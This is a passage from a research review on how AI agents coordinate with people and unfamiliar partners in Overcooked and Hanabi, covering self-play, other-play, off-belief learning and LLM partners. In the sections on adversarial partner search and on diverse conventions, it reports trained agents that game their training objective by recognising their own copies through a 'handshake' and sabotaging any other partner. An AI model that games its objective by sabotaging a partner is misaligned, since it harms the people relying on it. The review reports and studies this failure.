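They suspect that the differences were smaller with real people because, unlike a clone, a person can work out an agent's habits and adjust to them. In Cramped Room, for example, people learned to keep out of the corner that the agent kept walking through. Better scores may therefore partly reflect the person's effort. But this adjustment doesn't always raise scores. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game as they developed shared strategies, while pairs of a person and an AI stayed about the same.

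### Training with many partners

The main response to these failures has been to train an agent with many different partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, called their version fictitious co-play. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights, so that each could settle on its own routine, and saved a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent to do well with all 96 copies. The 32 agents were trained separately, whereas agents in ordinary population training learn together and tend to end up playing alike.

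Adding half-trained and untrained partners to the agent's training raised the average number of soups delivered per game from 4.7 to 10.6 when it played with a cloned human, and from 1.0 to 8.6 when its partner acted at random. In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than both a self-play agent and an agent trained with a cloned human, and people preferred it.

This suggested that designers could do without human data, but the cloned human in that comparison had learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a new comparison with 80 people that found the opposite. It used Counter Circuit and a harder version called Multi-strategy Counter, where the cooks can make either onion or tomato soup and one wrong ingredient can ruin the pot. The agent trained with a cloned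 human scored twice as much as fictitious co-play in the first kitchen and about two and a half times as much in the second. This time fictitious co-play had only 24 saved partners to learn from, so in each study the losing method had less to learn from.

Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, replaces the fixed list of partners with a generator. A neural network learns to compress a recorded game into a short list of numbers, $z$, that captures a player's style, and to reproduce the player's actions from those numbers. Drawing new values of $z$ then produces new partners, including blends of the recorded ones. The recordings can come from artificial players, people or both. To make the most of a few human games, Liang and colleagues first trained the generator on artificial players, then adjusted it to the human games and drew values of $z$ near the human average.

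The table gives average scores with real people. The "varied population" is a set of self-play agents that also earned a reward for behaving differently from one another.

| How the agent's partners were made | Human data? | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | No | 26 | 34 |
| GAMMA, from fictitious co-play partners | No | 58 | 65 |
| Varied population | No | 76 | 64 |
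| GAMMA, from the varied population | No | 81 | 88 |
| Cloned human | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA, from human games only | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA, from the varied population and human games | Yes | 91 | 93 |

The combination of artificial and human games scored highest in both kitchens. In Counter Circuit, it scored 10 points more than the same generator without human games, a gain of nearly three times the standard error of the difference. The 5-point gain in Multi-strategy Counter is barely larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. In that harder kitchen, the combination was also not significantly better than the simple cloned human, which did surprisingly well.

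Drawing partners at random wastes training time on partners that the agent already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, therefore trained a second program to look for difficult ones. If this program simply looked for the lowest scores, it would choose useless partners, such as one that stands in a corner. Instead, it maximises the agent's regret,

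$$V(\pi_P, \pi_P) - V(\pi_P, \pi_C),$$

where $\pi_P$ is the generated partner and $\pi_C$ the agent in training. The regret is high when the partner does well with its own copy but badly with the agent. The search program can choose $z$ but cannot alter the generator, which stops it from inventing partners that recognise their own copies and sabotage everyone else, a problem in earlier work.

When tested with 40 people, this method, GOAT, scored 38 per cent more than the version of GAMMA that uses no human data in Multi-strategy Counter, but not significantly more in Counter Circuit. The size of the gain is more informative than the significance tests, because one reported $p$-value is about $10^{-180}$, which is hard to reconcile with at most 40 games per agent.

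### Unfamiliar situations and clashing conventions

Carroll and colleagues had acknowledged that training with a cloned human might help only because the clone is erratic and takes the agent into more varied situations, whether or not it resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training a single agent on many kitchens to see whether self-play would then produce more general ways of cooperating.

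Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found strong support for the doubt in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten self-play agents for each kitchen and then paired them with one another, a test called cross-play. They then trained ten more, which started games from positions that had come up when different agents played together. These agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they could not agree on conventions with one another.

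| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with a copy | Ordinary training: with a stranger | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, strangers did as well as copies even after ordinary training. In the other three, training from varied starting positions greatly improved the scores with strangers. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in the original game come from unfamiliar situations, such as a plate on an unusual counter, rather than from incompatible strategies. Some of the problem remains in Coordination Ring, where strangers still score 71 points less than copies. The starting positions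 came from games between the agents that would later play together, so they may have prepared the agents for one another's habits, which would not help with people.

To test conventions properly, researchers designed new kitchens in which each cook sees only nearby squares, and sometimes only one cook can see the recipe. Self-play agents invent codes for these kitchens. For example, one agent puts an ingredient on the middle counter to tell the other what to cook, but a partner it hasn't trained with misreads the signal. In one simple kitchen, where cooks can lose points for mistakes, self-play agents averaged 154 with a copy and −55 with an unfamiliar partner. Training from varied starting states raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17. Other-play, a training method that discourages arbitrary codes, reached 4, and fictitious co-play reached 46. These tests had no human players.

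Jha and colleagues did almost exactly what Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained one agent by self-play on a huge number of automatically generated kitchens, then tested it with 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It scored higher than fictitious co-play agents trained in the same generated kitchens, but lower than E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner partly random and learns to predict its actions. But people found Jha and colleagues' agent more adaptive and less frustrating than any of the others, and it collided with them least often.

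Training in varied kitchens does not, however, remove the need for conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind on a task in which two players must meet at one of two goals. This is Schelling's heads-or-tails game on a grid, except that the players can watch each other move. With new partners and new goal positions, Jha and colleagues' method scored about half as much as a method that also varied the training partners.

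### The newest results and the value of human data

Zhang and colleagues' agent trained with six partners, each saved at three stages of training, across a wide range of kitchens. It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a test with 73 people in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Their agent scored significantly higher than agents from five earlier methods, including fictitious co-play and the method of Jha and colleagues, and people rated it the most adaptive.

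The agent also seems to adjust to its partner's skill. In one situation, the nearest pot contains one onion and another pot contains two. With a skilled artificial partner, the agent usually adds its onion to the nearest pot, since the partner is likely to finish filling it. With a beginner, it prefers the pot with two onions, which needs only one more, so that at least one soup gets made.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports higher average scores with people in all five original kitchens when an agent predicts its partner's behaviour and acts on the prediction. For example, if the agent expects the person to deliver a finished soup, it can start on the next batch of onions instead of going to fetch the same soup.

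It is harder to tell whether human data still helps. Chaudhary and colleagues showed that GOAT does better with people than an agent trained with a model cloned from human play, but they didn't compare it with the version of GAMMA that used human games. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their agent with GAMMA, GOAT, or any agent trained on human data. They also left out E3T, which had scored higher than Jha and colleagues' agent. Scores can't be compared across studies because the games differ in length and the participants differ in experience.

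The strongest new agents of 2025 and 2026 used no human games, so an agent can do well without them. The best direct evidence that human games help is still Liang and colleagues' comparison, in which a small number of them improved an already strong agent, clearly in one kitchen and perhaps in the other. Human data should matter more in kitchens that depend on a shared code, because varied practice can teach an agent that codes differ but not which one people use.

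### How many kinds of partner can one agent suit?

Rohin Shah, who wrote the original Overcooked paper with Carroll and others, has argued that the wider the range of partners an agent must suit, the less well it can coordinate with any of them. An agent that has to say the same word as its partner, "heads" or "tails", can probably manage it if the partner is a person, but has no hope if the partner is arbitrary. Going by Schelling's survey, an agent that knows its partner is human can say heads and expect to match about 86 per cent of the time. If the partner is equally likely to be a machine that favours tails just as strongly, the agent can't expect to match more than 50 per cent of the time, whichever word it says.

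Results in Overcooked show signs of this trade-off. In the simple kitchen where self-play agents scored 154 with a copy of themselves, fictitious co-play agents scored 64 with a copy of themselves, although they did much better with strangers. Gessler and colleagues note that the small number of training partners may be partly to blame. GAMMA's improvement in Counter Circuit also fits Shah's argument, since it came from concentrating on partners that resembled people. However, the generator had also learned from human games.

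The opposing view is that a capable agent needs no model of people in advance, because it could adapt to whichever player it meets. This can work if the game lasts long enough. Suppose a partner says heads or tails in each round according to a fixed rule. The agent gives every possible rule a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. In each round it predicts the word that has more weight behind it, then discards the rules that were wrong. Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so if the true rule started with weight $w$, the agent makes at most

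$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w}$$

mistakes. With a million equally weighted rules, that is at most 19. If knowledge of people lets the agent give the true rule a weight of one quarter, it is at most 2.

Nineteen mistakes may be acceptable in a cooking game but disastrous elsewhere, and the bound does not apply if the partner changes her rule in response to the agent. Shah doubted the number of mistakes would be small in practice, and pointed out that an agent updating on a person's behaviour is learning about people anyway. An agent that starts without a concept of a person might also fail to distinguish her from her phone or her car, which would matter once it also had to infer her goals. Shah agreed that AI systems would probably learn to play well with whatever they meet, but expected them to have a good concept of a human by then.

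## Hanabi: coordinating with a partner whose conventions are unknown

In the original Overcooked kitchens, both cooks see everything, so an agent can often cooperate without a code if it has practised in enough situations. The card game Hanabi makes this much harder because players see everyone's cards except their own. They share one score and all know the goal, but each has information that the others need. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI agents, playing both with copies of themselves and with partners they have never met.

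### What a hint means

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team builds a pile in each colour from 1 to 5 and scores a point for each card on the piles, so the maximum score is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card of that kind in another player's hand. Discarding a card or completing a pile returns a token. After three wrong plays, the game ends with a score of zero.

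Bard and colleagues calculate that a two-player team can give at most 29 hints if it is to play all 25 cards. The team starts with 8 hint tokens, gains 4 by completing piles, and can recover at most 17 by discarding, because at least 8 of the 25 unneeded cards are still in the players' hands at the end. Telling someone both the colour and the number of a card usually takes two hints, so the team can't identify every card it needs to play, even though one hint can cover several cards.

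Players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If your partner points out a single red card early in the game, she has told you only that it is red. But she is unlikely to have used a hint on a useless card, so it is probably a red 1 that you can play. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners reason this way in their first game.

Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose that white is the only pile ready for a 2, and Ann tells Carl he has a 2, which is red. Carl will think it is the white 2 and try to play it. Ben, who plays before Carl, can see the red 2 and assumes Ann would not set up a mistake. He concludes that he must be holding the red 1, probably as his newest card, and plays it. Carl can then play his red 2 successfully, so one hint gets two cards played. If Ben had taken the hint literally, Carl would have misplayed the red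 2 and the team would have lost a life.

Another group could give the same hints different meanings. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, uses two opposite dialects. In one, a colour hint means that the player should play the newest card it points out, and a number hint means that she should keep the cards it points out. The other swaps these meanings. Players with different dialects will confuse the cards they should play with the cards they should keep.

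### High scores with copies, low scores with strangers

Agents trained by self-play invent such codes without help. For the two-player game, Bard and colleagues report best self-play scores of 22.7 for a standard method and 23.9 for one that tracks what every player could infer. They then paired the ten best of 50 separately trained agents with one another. Each agent scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply in the mixed pairs, some of which scored almost nothing. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner to discard the fourth card, while another used the choice of colour to show which card to play.

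In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with a stronger method. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took this as an instruction to play its second.

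### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues use the term *zero-shot coordination* for the task of training agents separately so that they do well together the first time they meet. The designers are allowed to agree on a training method but not on what the agents will do.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both players pull the same one. The levers have no labels, so only the payoffs distinguish them.

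An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1. When it meets an agent from another training run, the two match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they score 0.9 every time. This is also an equilibrium, since a player who alone switches to another lever gets nothing.

Pulling the 0.9 lever makes sense even with serious doubts about the partner. Suppose she pulls it with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Then the 0.9 lever earns $0.9q$ on average and each of the others earns $(1-q)/9$, so the 0.9 lever is better whenever $q$ is above about 11 per cent.

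An agent trained with a large population of self-play partners would instead learn to avoid the 0.9 lever. None of those partners ever pulls it, so the agent can do no better than choose among the other nine at random, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* points out.

If one of the nine better levers were painted red, it would be a focal point, and two people might well both pull it and score 1.

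### Training with relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains an agent with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled. It maximises

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, all equally likely. In the lever game, these shuffle the nine equal levers. A policy of pulling one particular lever among the nine scores 1 in self-play but only 1/9 here, because its relabelled partner could pull any of them. The 0.9 lever scores 0.9 either way, so other-play selects it.

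In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in $5! = 120$ ways. During training, each agent sees the colours in its own random order. If one agent names blue to mean "discard your first card", its partner may see green, so the code fails and the agents stop using it. Players must play the numbers in order, so the numbers are not interchangeable and agents can still build codes on them. Agents can also give every colour hint the same arbitrary meaning. For example, one other-play agent used any colour hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card.

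Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which the agent predicts which of its cards it can play raised the score to 17.65 without other-play and to 22.07 with it. All of these agents scored about 24 with copies of themselves, so their self-play scores did not predict how well they would do with separately trained partners.

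Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. Both averages include points from failed games, so they would be lower under the official rule. The sample is small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 deals and worse on only three.

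The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random training seed. Despite this good cross-play score, the agent did badly with people. Agents from nearly identical training runs can share habits that no human has.

### What relabelling leaves undecided

Other-play works only if the designer can list the symmetries. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but it would be harder for the folders on someone's computer. If the designer wrongly treats two things as interchangeable, the agent loses a distinction that people might use to coordinate.

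Even with the right symmetries, several incompatible solutions can remain. *A New Formalism* shows this by framing the problem as a game between designers. Each designer receives the same task with randomly shuffled labels, trains a pair of agents on it, and keeps one. These agents then play together, and every designer receives the resulting score. The goal is to find one training algorithm to recommend to all the designers.

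Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the best choice. A game with two levers and two rounds is a counterexample. In each round, the players score 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. In the first round, they can only choose at random. If they don't match, they choose at random again. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching, but they won't match if one repeats and the other switches.

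Under either rule, the players average 0 in the first round and $\tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$ in the second. The two rules score equally under other-play, so separate training runs may produce different ones. When a repeater is paired with a switcher, they always fail in the second round after succeeding in the first, and they average −0.5 in the second round. The same kind of tie may explain why the simpler other-play agents in Hanabi still scored over 8 points less with strangers than with copies of themselves.

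All designers could use the same tie-breaking function, which gives every solution a number and selects the solution with the highest. *A New Formalism* proves that this is optimal in the designers' game. The function can be arbitrary, such as a neural network with random weights, as long as everyone uses it. But the designers have then agreed on a convention in advance, which is what zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. The paper therefore proposes letting designers share general ideas but not code or random seeds, although it notes that the line between the two is vague.

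Small differences in how designers write the code may matter less than feared. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 versions of other-play for the cooperative game Yokai. Agents from the 11 versions that learned to play well enough averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. However, one team wrote all the versions, which differed only in technical details.

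### Reading actions at face value

A year after other-play, several of the same researchers found a way to prevent private codes without listing symmetries (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021, *Off-Belief Learning*). In their method, an agent assumes that everyone has acted at random so far but will play well from now on. Hints in Hanabi are always true, so even a random player's hint tells the agent that a card is green. But the agent can't infer anything from the partner's decision to mention green, because it assumes the partner chose the hint at random.

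Write $\tau$ for what the agent has seen, $h$ for the full state of the game including the hidden cards, and $B_0(\tau)$ for the agent's belief about $h$ if all earlier moves were random. The value of an action $a$ is then

$$Q(a \mid \tau) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim B_0(\tau)}\big[R(h, a) + V_{\pi_1}(h')\big],$$

where $h'$ is the next state and $V_{\pi_1}$ is the return from then on if everyone follows the new policy $\pi_1$. The agent chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities based on these values. The two assumptions have different jobs. Treating past moves as random stops codes from forming, while expecting good play in future gives the agent a reason to hint at all.

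Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given starting policy and level of noise, the method has only one solution, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy. The proof assumes that players take turns. If they act at the same time, as in the lever game, the method does not determine which of two equally good options they should choose.

"Off-Belief Learning" uses a small game to show what agents lose by avoiding arbitrary conventions. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also quit for a small reward. Self-play agents learn to use the light, but half of them use it for the cat and half for the dog, so agents trained separately score 10 about half the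 time and −10 otherwise. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and always score 5, which is 5 points less than they would have scored with a partner who understood the light. If Bob reads the light correctly with probability $p$, using it earns $10p - 10(1-p)$ on average, so it beats removing the barrier only when $p$ is above 75 per cent.

The method can also reintroduce conventions in a controlled way. A level-2 agent assumes that past moves came from the level-1 agent instead of a random player. If its partner passes up a move that looks useful, the agent infers that she can see a problem with that move. Level-3 and level-4 agents likewise assume that past moves came from the level below. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi, including scores with a model trained to imitate human players.

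| Agent | With a copy | With a separately trained agent | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

When it plays with copies of itself, the level-1 agent scores about 3 points less than agents that use conventions. It usually waits until it knows both the colour and the number of a card before playing it, which uses up hints. But with the clone, it scores 5 points more than an other-play agent does. Two other-play agents can understand each other well while using number codes that mean nothing to people.

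A level-1 agent assumes its partner acts at random, so it would be nearly useless as an assistant to someone whose goal it doesn't know. In the two-recipe kitchen, a random cook is as likely to add a tomato when she wants a sandwich as when she wants soup, so the robot would learn nothing about her goal from seeing her add one. Hanabi is different because its rules require hints to be true, so even a random player's hints are informative. A level-2 robot would assume that the cook acts to make her dish but doesn't expect it to learn from her, much like the literal human.

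### Human-like partners and real people

The human clone is a weak test partner because it often blunders in situations that its training data don't cover. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built better partners from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. They trained clones on these games, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from the clones' behaviour. In three-player games among themselves, the clones scored zero at least 66 per cent of the time, while the improved partners did so less than 1 per cent of the time. In two-player games, the improved partners still predicted people's exact moves 63 per cent of the time.

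The researchers keep these partners on their own server so that nobody can train against them, and have published only 3,079 of the human games. The table gives average scores with the human-like partners.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Trained with a clone | Published games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
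| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Clone improved by self-play | Published games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Clone | Published games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Trained with a clone | All games | 22.6 | 18.8 |

In the two-player game, off-belief learning, which uses no human data, scored higher than any method that used the small published dataset. But when Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent with a clone trained on all the recorded games, it scored 22.6, almost as much as the human-like partners score with each other. Enough human data therefore seems to help when players depend on a shared code. The comparison favours that agent somewhat, because its test partners learned from the same games.

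All the recorded players also followed one published family of conventions, H-group, so the challenge measures how well an agent coordinates with that community. Dizdarević and colleagues left testing their partners against real people to future work.

Even experts find it hard to play with strangers, because their conventions help most when their partners know them too. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that two agents trained on human data did better than experts with over 500 hours of experience when both played with a varied group of unfamiliar people. The human experts did clearly better than the agents when the partners were other experts, though each group played few games.

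People do not always prefer the agent that scores higher. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), learned agents had by then slightly outperformed agents with hand-written rules, but people still considered the rule-based agents better teammates. Designers write those rules to match human conventions, which may make the agents' moves easier to understand. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared an agent whose hints carried implied meanings with one that chose hints for their literal information. In that study, 41 per cent of the people who played with the first agent thought their partner was human, compared with 24 per cent for the second.

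### Language models as partners

Language models may have already learned human conventions, since their training text includes some writing about Hanabi. In Dizdarević and colleagues' two-player challenge, the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 5.4 points without a description of the players' conventions and 9.9 with one. In the three-player game, it averaged 14.4 without the description and 14.6 with it, slightly more than any other agent limited to the published games. Each of these averages comes from 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

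Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models, mostly from 2025, in teams of identical copies. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, even though teams kept their points when they failed a game. When one copy of a stronger model replaced a member of a weaker model's team, the mixed team scored between the two models' own teams. Agents trained by self-play usually score very poorly when mixed, so this result suggests that language models don't rely on private codes as much, but the researchers tested only one pair of models.

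Language models can still choose clashing conventions in a simpler game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had language models play the cat-and-dog game and told them they would be scored with independently developed partners. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have had by removing the barrier. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that nothing favoured either code, then used the light to mean a cat. GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog, which it considered the natural reading, and guessed wrong.

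Some models turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution that several larger ones missed. More reasoning led some models to remove the barrier more often and others less often. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

The models also overestimated how well they could predict themselves. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the barrier in only about 5 per cent of games, down from 75 per cent. Instead, it nearly always turned on the light, for both cats and dogs.

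Hayler and colleagues improved the results by giving every model the same short text with general principles of coordination. The models then consistently removed the barrier and scored 5. Both partners must receive the text before they meet, as with a shared tie-breaking function, but a person using an assistant will not usually have read the assistant's instructions.

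## Learning a partner's convention over repeated play

Someone who uses the same assistant every day doesn't have to agree on a code with it in advance, because the assistant can learn her code from its wrong guesses. For example, suppose the two play a repeated game in which each says "heads" or "tails" and they try to match. If the person always says tails and the assistant repeats whatever she said last, they match from the second round onwards.

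This fails if she adapts in the same way. Suppose she says tails, the assistant says heads, and each then switches to the other's word. They miss again, switch again, and never match. If each flips a coin after a miss, they need two more rounds on average to match. So whether an assistant can learn a convention through repeated play depends partly on what the person does while it learns.

### One module for the task, one for the partner

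Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, first tested whether people keep the conventions they form. In 23 pairs, partners sat in separate rooms and each chose one of four levers. A pair scored only if both people chose the same good lever, and they saw each other's choice after every try. When levers 2 and 4 were both good, 13 pairs matched on a good lever on the first try, and 22 did by the fifth. When the same levers were good again in a later task, 22 pairs matched on the first try, 21 of them on the lever they had settled on before. In another situation, with different good levers, only 11 pairs matched on the first try.

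The agent that Shih and colleagues designed relies on this persistence. It has one neural network for the task and a separate one for each partner. The task module takes the state $s$ and gives each action a probability $g^t(a \mid s)$, along with a list of numbers $z$ that summarises the situation. The module for partner $i$ takes $z$ and gives its own probabilities. The agent's policy is proportional to the product:

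$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto g^t(a \mid s)\; g^p_i(a \mid z).$$

If levers 2 and 4 are both good, the task module should give each a probability of one half. The partner module then breaks the tie, for example by choosing lever 4 when the partner prefers it.

Nothing in the product forces this division of labour, because the partner modules could learn everything. Shih and colleagues therefore train the modules together by reinforcement learning, playing with each partner in turn, and add a penalty:

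$$D(s) = \sum_a \Big|\, g^t(a \mid s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a \mid s)\Big|.$$

This pulls the task module towards the agent's average behaviour across its $n$ partners, which is a sensible way to act before it knows a new partner's habits. The agent immediately takes any action that every partner requires, and where partners differ, it tries the options that have worked with at least one of them.

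To adapt to a new partner, Shih and colleagues keep the trained task module, add a new partner module, and continue training both. To adapt to a new task, they freeze the partner modules and retrain the task module with half of the old partners. They then combine the retrained task module with the partner modules for the other half, with whom the agent has never played the new task.

They tested this on a lever game, a block game and a small version of Hanabi with one colour. The agent with the penalty generally adapted to new partners faster than the alternatives, which included a single shared network and a modular agent without the penalty. In the lever and block games, it also did better than that modular agent on new tasks with old partners.

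In the block game, one player sees where a red and a blue block belong on a two-by-two grid but can move only the red one. The other player moves the blue block without seeing the goal. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, the first player signals where the blue block belongs by putting the red block horizontally opposite that position, and later moves the red block to its own goal. With four positions, there are 24 one-to-one codes of this kind.

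The block game has the form of an assistance game, but the learning agent had the informed role. It learned which signals its partner understood, whereas an assistant has to learn what a person's signals mean. Its partners were programs, although Shih and colleagues based some of them on choices recorded in the human study. For the new tasks, they used partners designed to keep their habits, so those results show what the agent gains if habits persist.

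### Partners that clash, and partners that cheat

An assistant should learn a person's convention more easily if it encountered a similar one in training. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) set out to generate a varied set of conventions, treating two as different if players following them score badly together. Some earlier methods counted two policies as different if they chose different actions, even though two cooks who take different routes to the pot may work together perfectly.

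They train the conventions one after another. Each new policy $\pi_n$ should score well with a copy of itself and badly with $\pi^*$, the earlier policy that suits it best, so training maximises

$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha\, J(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the clash matters.

This objective rewards sabotage. An agent can begin each game by leaving a plate in an odd place, where a copy of itself would pick it up. If the plate stays there, the partner is not a copy, and the agent does nothing for the rest of the game. The two policies then score badly together even if they cook in the same way. Sarkar and colleagues call the opening move a handshake.

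Mixed play discourages sabotage by adding training games that begin with a random number of steps in which each player's moves come at random from either the old policy or the new one. Both players then follow the new policy, which is rewarded for scoring well. An agent that finds its plate untouched may therefore be in a game that it should try to win, so sabotage can lower its reward. The objective gains a third term, $+\beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*)$, where $J_M$ is the score in these games and $\beta$ is its weight.

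They tried several weights in a small game. Two players stand on a beam with five spaces, and each must move one or two spaces per turn. The players score for landing on the same space, and a perfect game is worth 2.

| Weight on mixed play | Score with a copy | Score with the earlier convention | Games with the earlier convention in which a player steps off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% |
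| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% |

Stepping off the beam never helps, so the first row shows sabotage. Too much mixed play is also a problem, because it leaves the new convention not very different from the old one. At a weight of 1, pairing the new convention with the old one gave perfect play in 24 per cent of games.

Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions for Overcooked and trained one agent to imitate all of them while also playing well with itself. They had 25 people play with this agent and three others. In the Coordination Ring layout, it scored 3.68 on average. The same method without mixed play scored 2.48, an agent trained on partners that merely chose different actions scored 2.24, and a self-play agent scored 2.08. A human expert scored 3.25, but with a separate group of only eight people, so the claim that the agent surpassed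 human level ($p = 0.045$) is less secure than its lead over the other agents.

The study also gives some of the most direct evidence on which conventions people follow. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to match moments in these games to the eight conventions. Twenty people mostly matched the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. Three mostly matched the eighth, and two the third. Nobody followed one convention perfectly. The classifier used the state of the kitchen, which depends on both cooks, so these counts partly reflect the agent's behaviour.

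The agent has no memory, so it can't learn which convention a particular person uses. It reacts to the current state and may abandon a routine that has been working. One participant complained that "sometimes you get into a flow, which the AI breaks after a while". Sarkar and colleagues suggest that future work use the history of play.

Short tests would reveal little of the benefit of learning a partner's convention. In the Overcooked study for *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, each person played only one 200-step game with each agent. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) used a longer test of 50 rounds. People formed conventions with other people, and GPT-5 formed them with GPT-5, but people and GPT-5 did not form them with each other.

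### Inferring which equilibrium a person follows

A robot can also work out the possible equilibria and infer from a person's movements which one she is following. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, tried this with two simulated arms sharing a table. Each arm has to fetch its own object and put it down, and the arms collide if both go at once. The players have separate goals, so this is not an assistance game, but they still have to select an equilibrium, in which either arm goes first while the other waits.

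The robot gives each equilibrium $a$ a probability proportional to

$$p_n(a)\, p_\alpha(a).$$

The factor $p_n$ represents a social norm that whoever can finish soonest goes first. The factor $p_\alpha$ represents the person's apparent personality. It starts uniform, then shifts towards equilibria that favour her if she has been pushing ahead, or the robot if she has been giving way. With simulated people, this robot was about as fast as a selfish robot that expects others to make way, and it caused far fewer emergency stops.

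In a pilot study with six real people, the robot that inferred their personality caused more stops than either the selfish robot or a very cautious one. Stops became rarer with the selfish and cautious robots as people gained experience, but with the robot that inferred personality they rose at first and then levelled off. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to avoid a robot with fixed habits but found a changing one harder to predict. The robot could also act faster than the people controlling the other arm, and the sample was too small for significance tests. Still, the result is what one would expect if two players are each trying to adjust to the other.

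### Assistance regret

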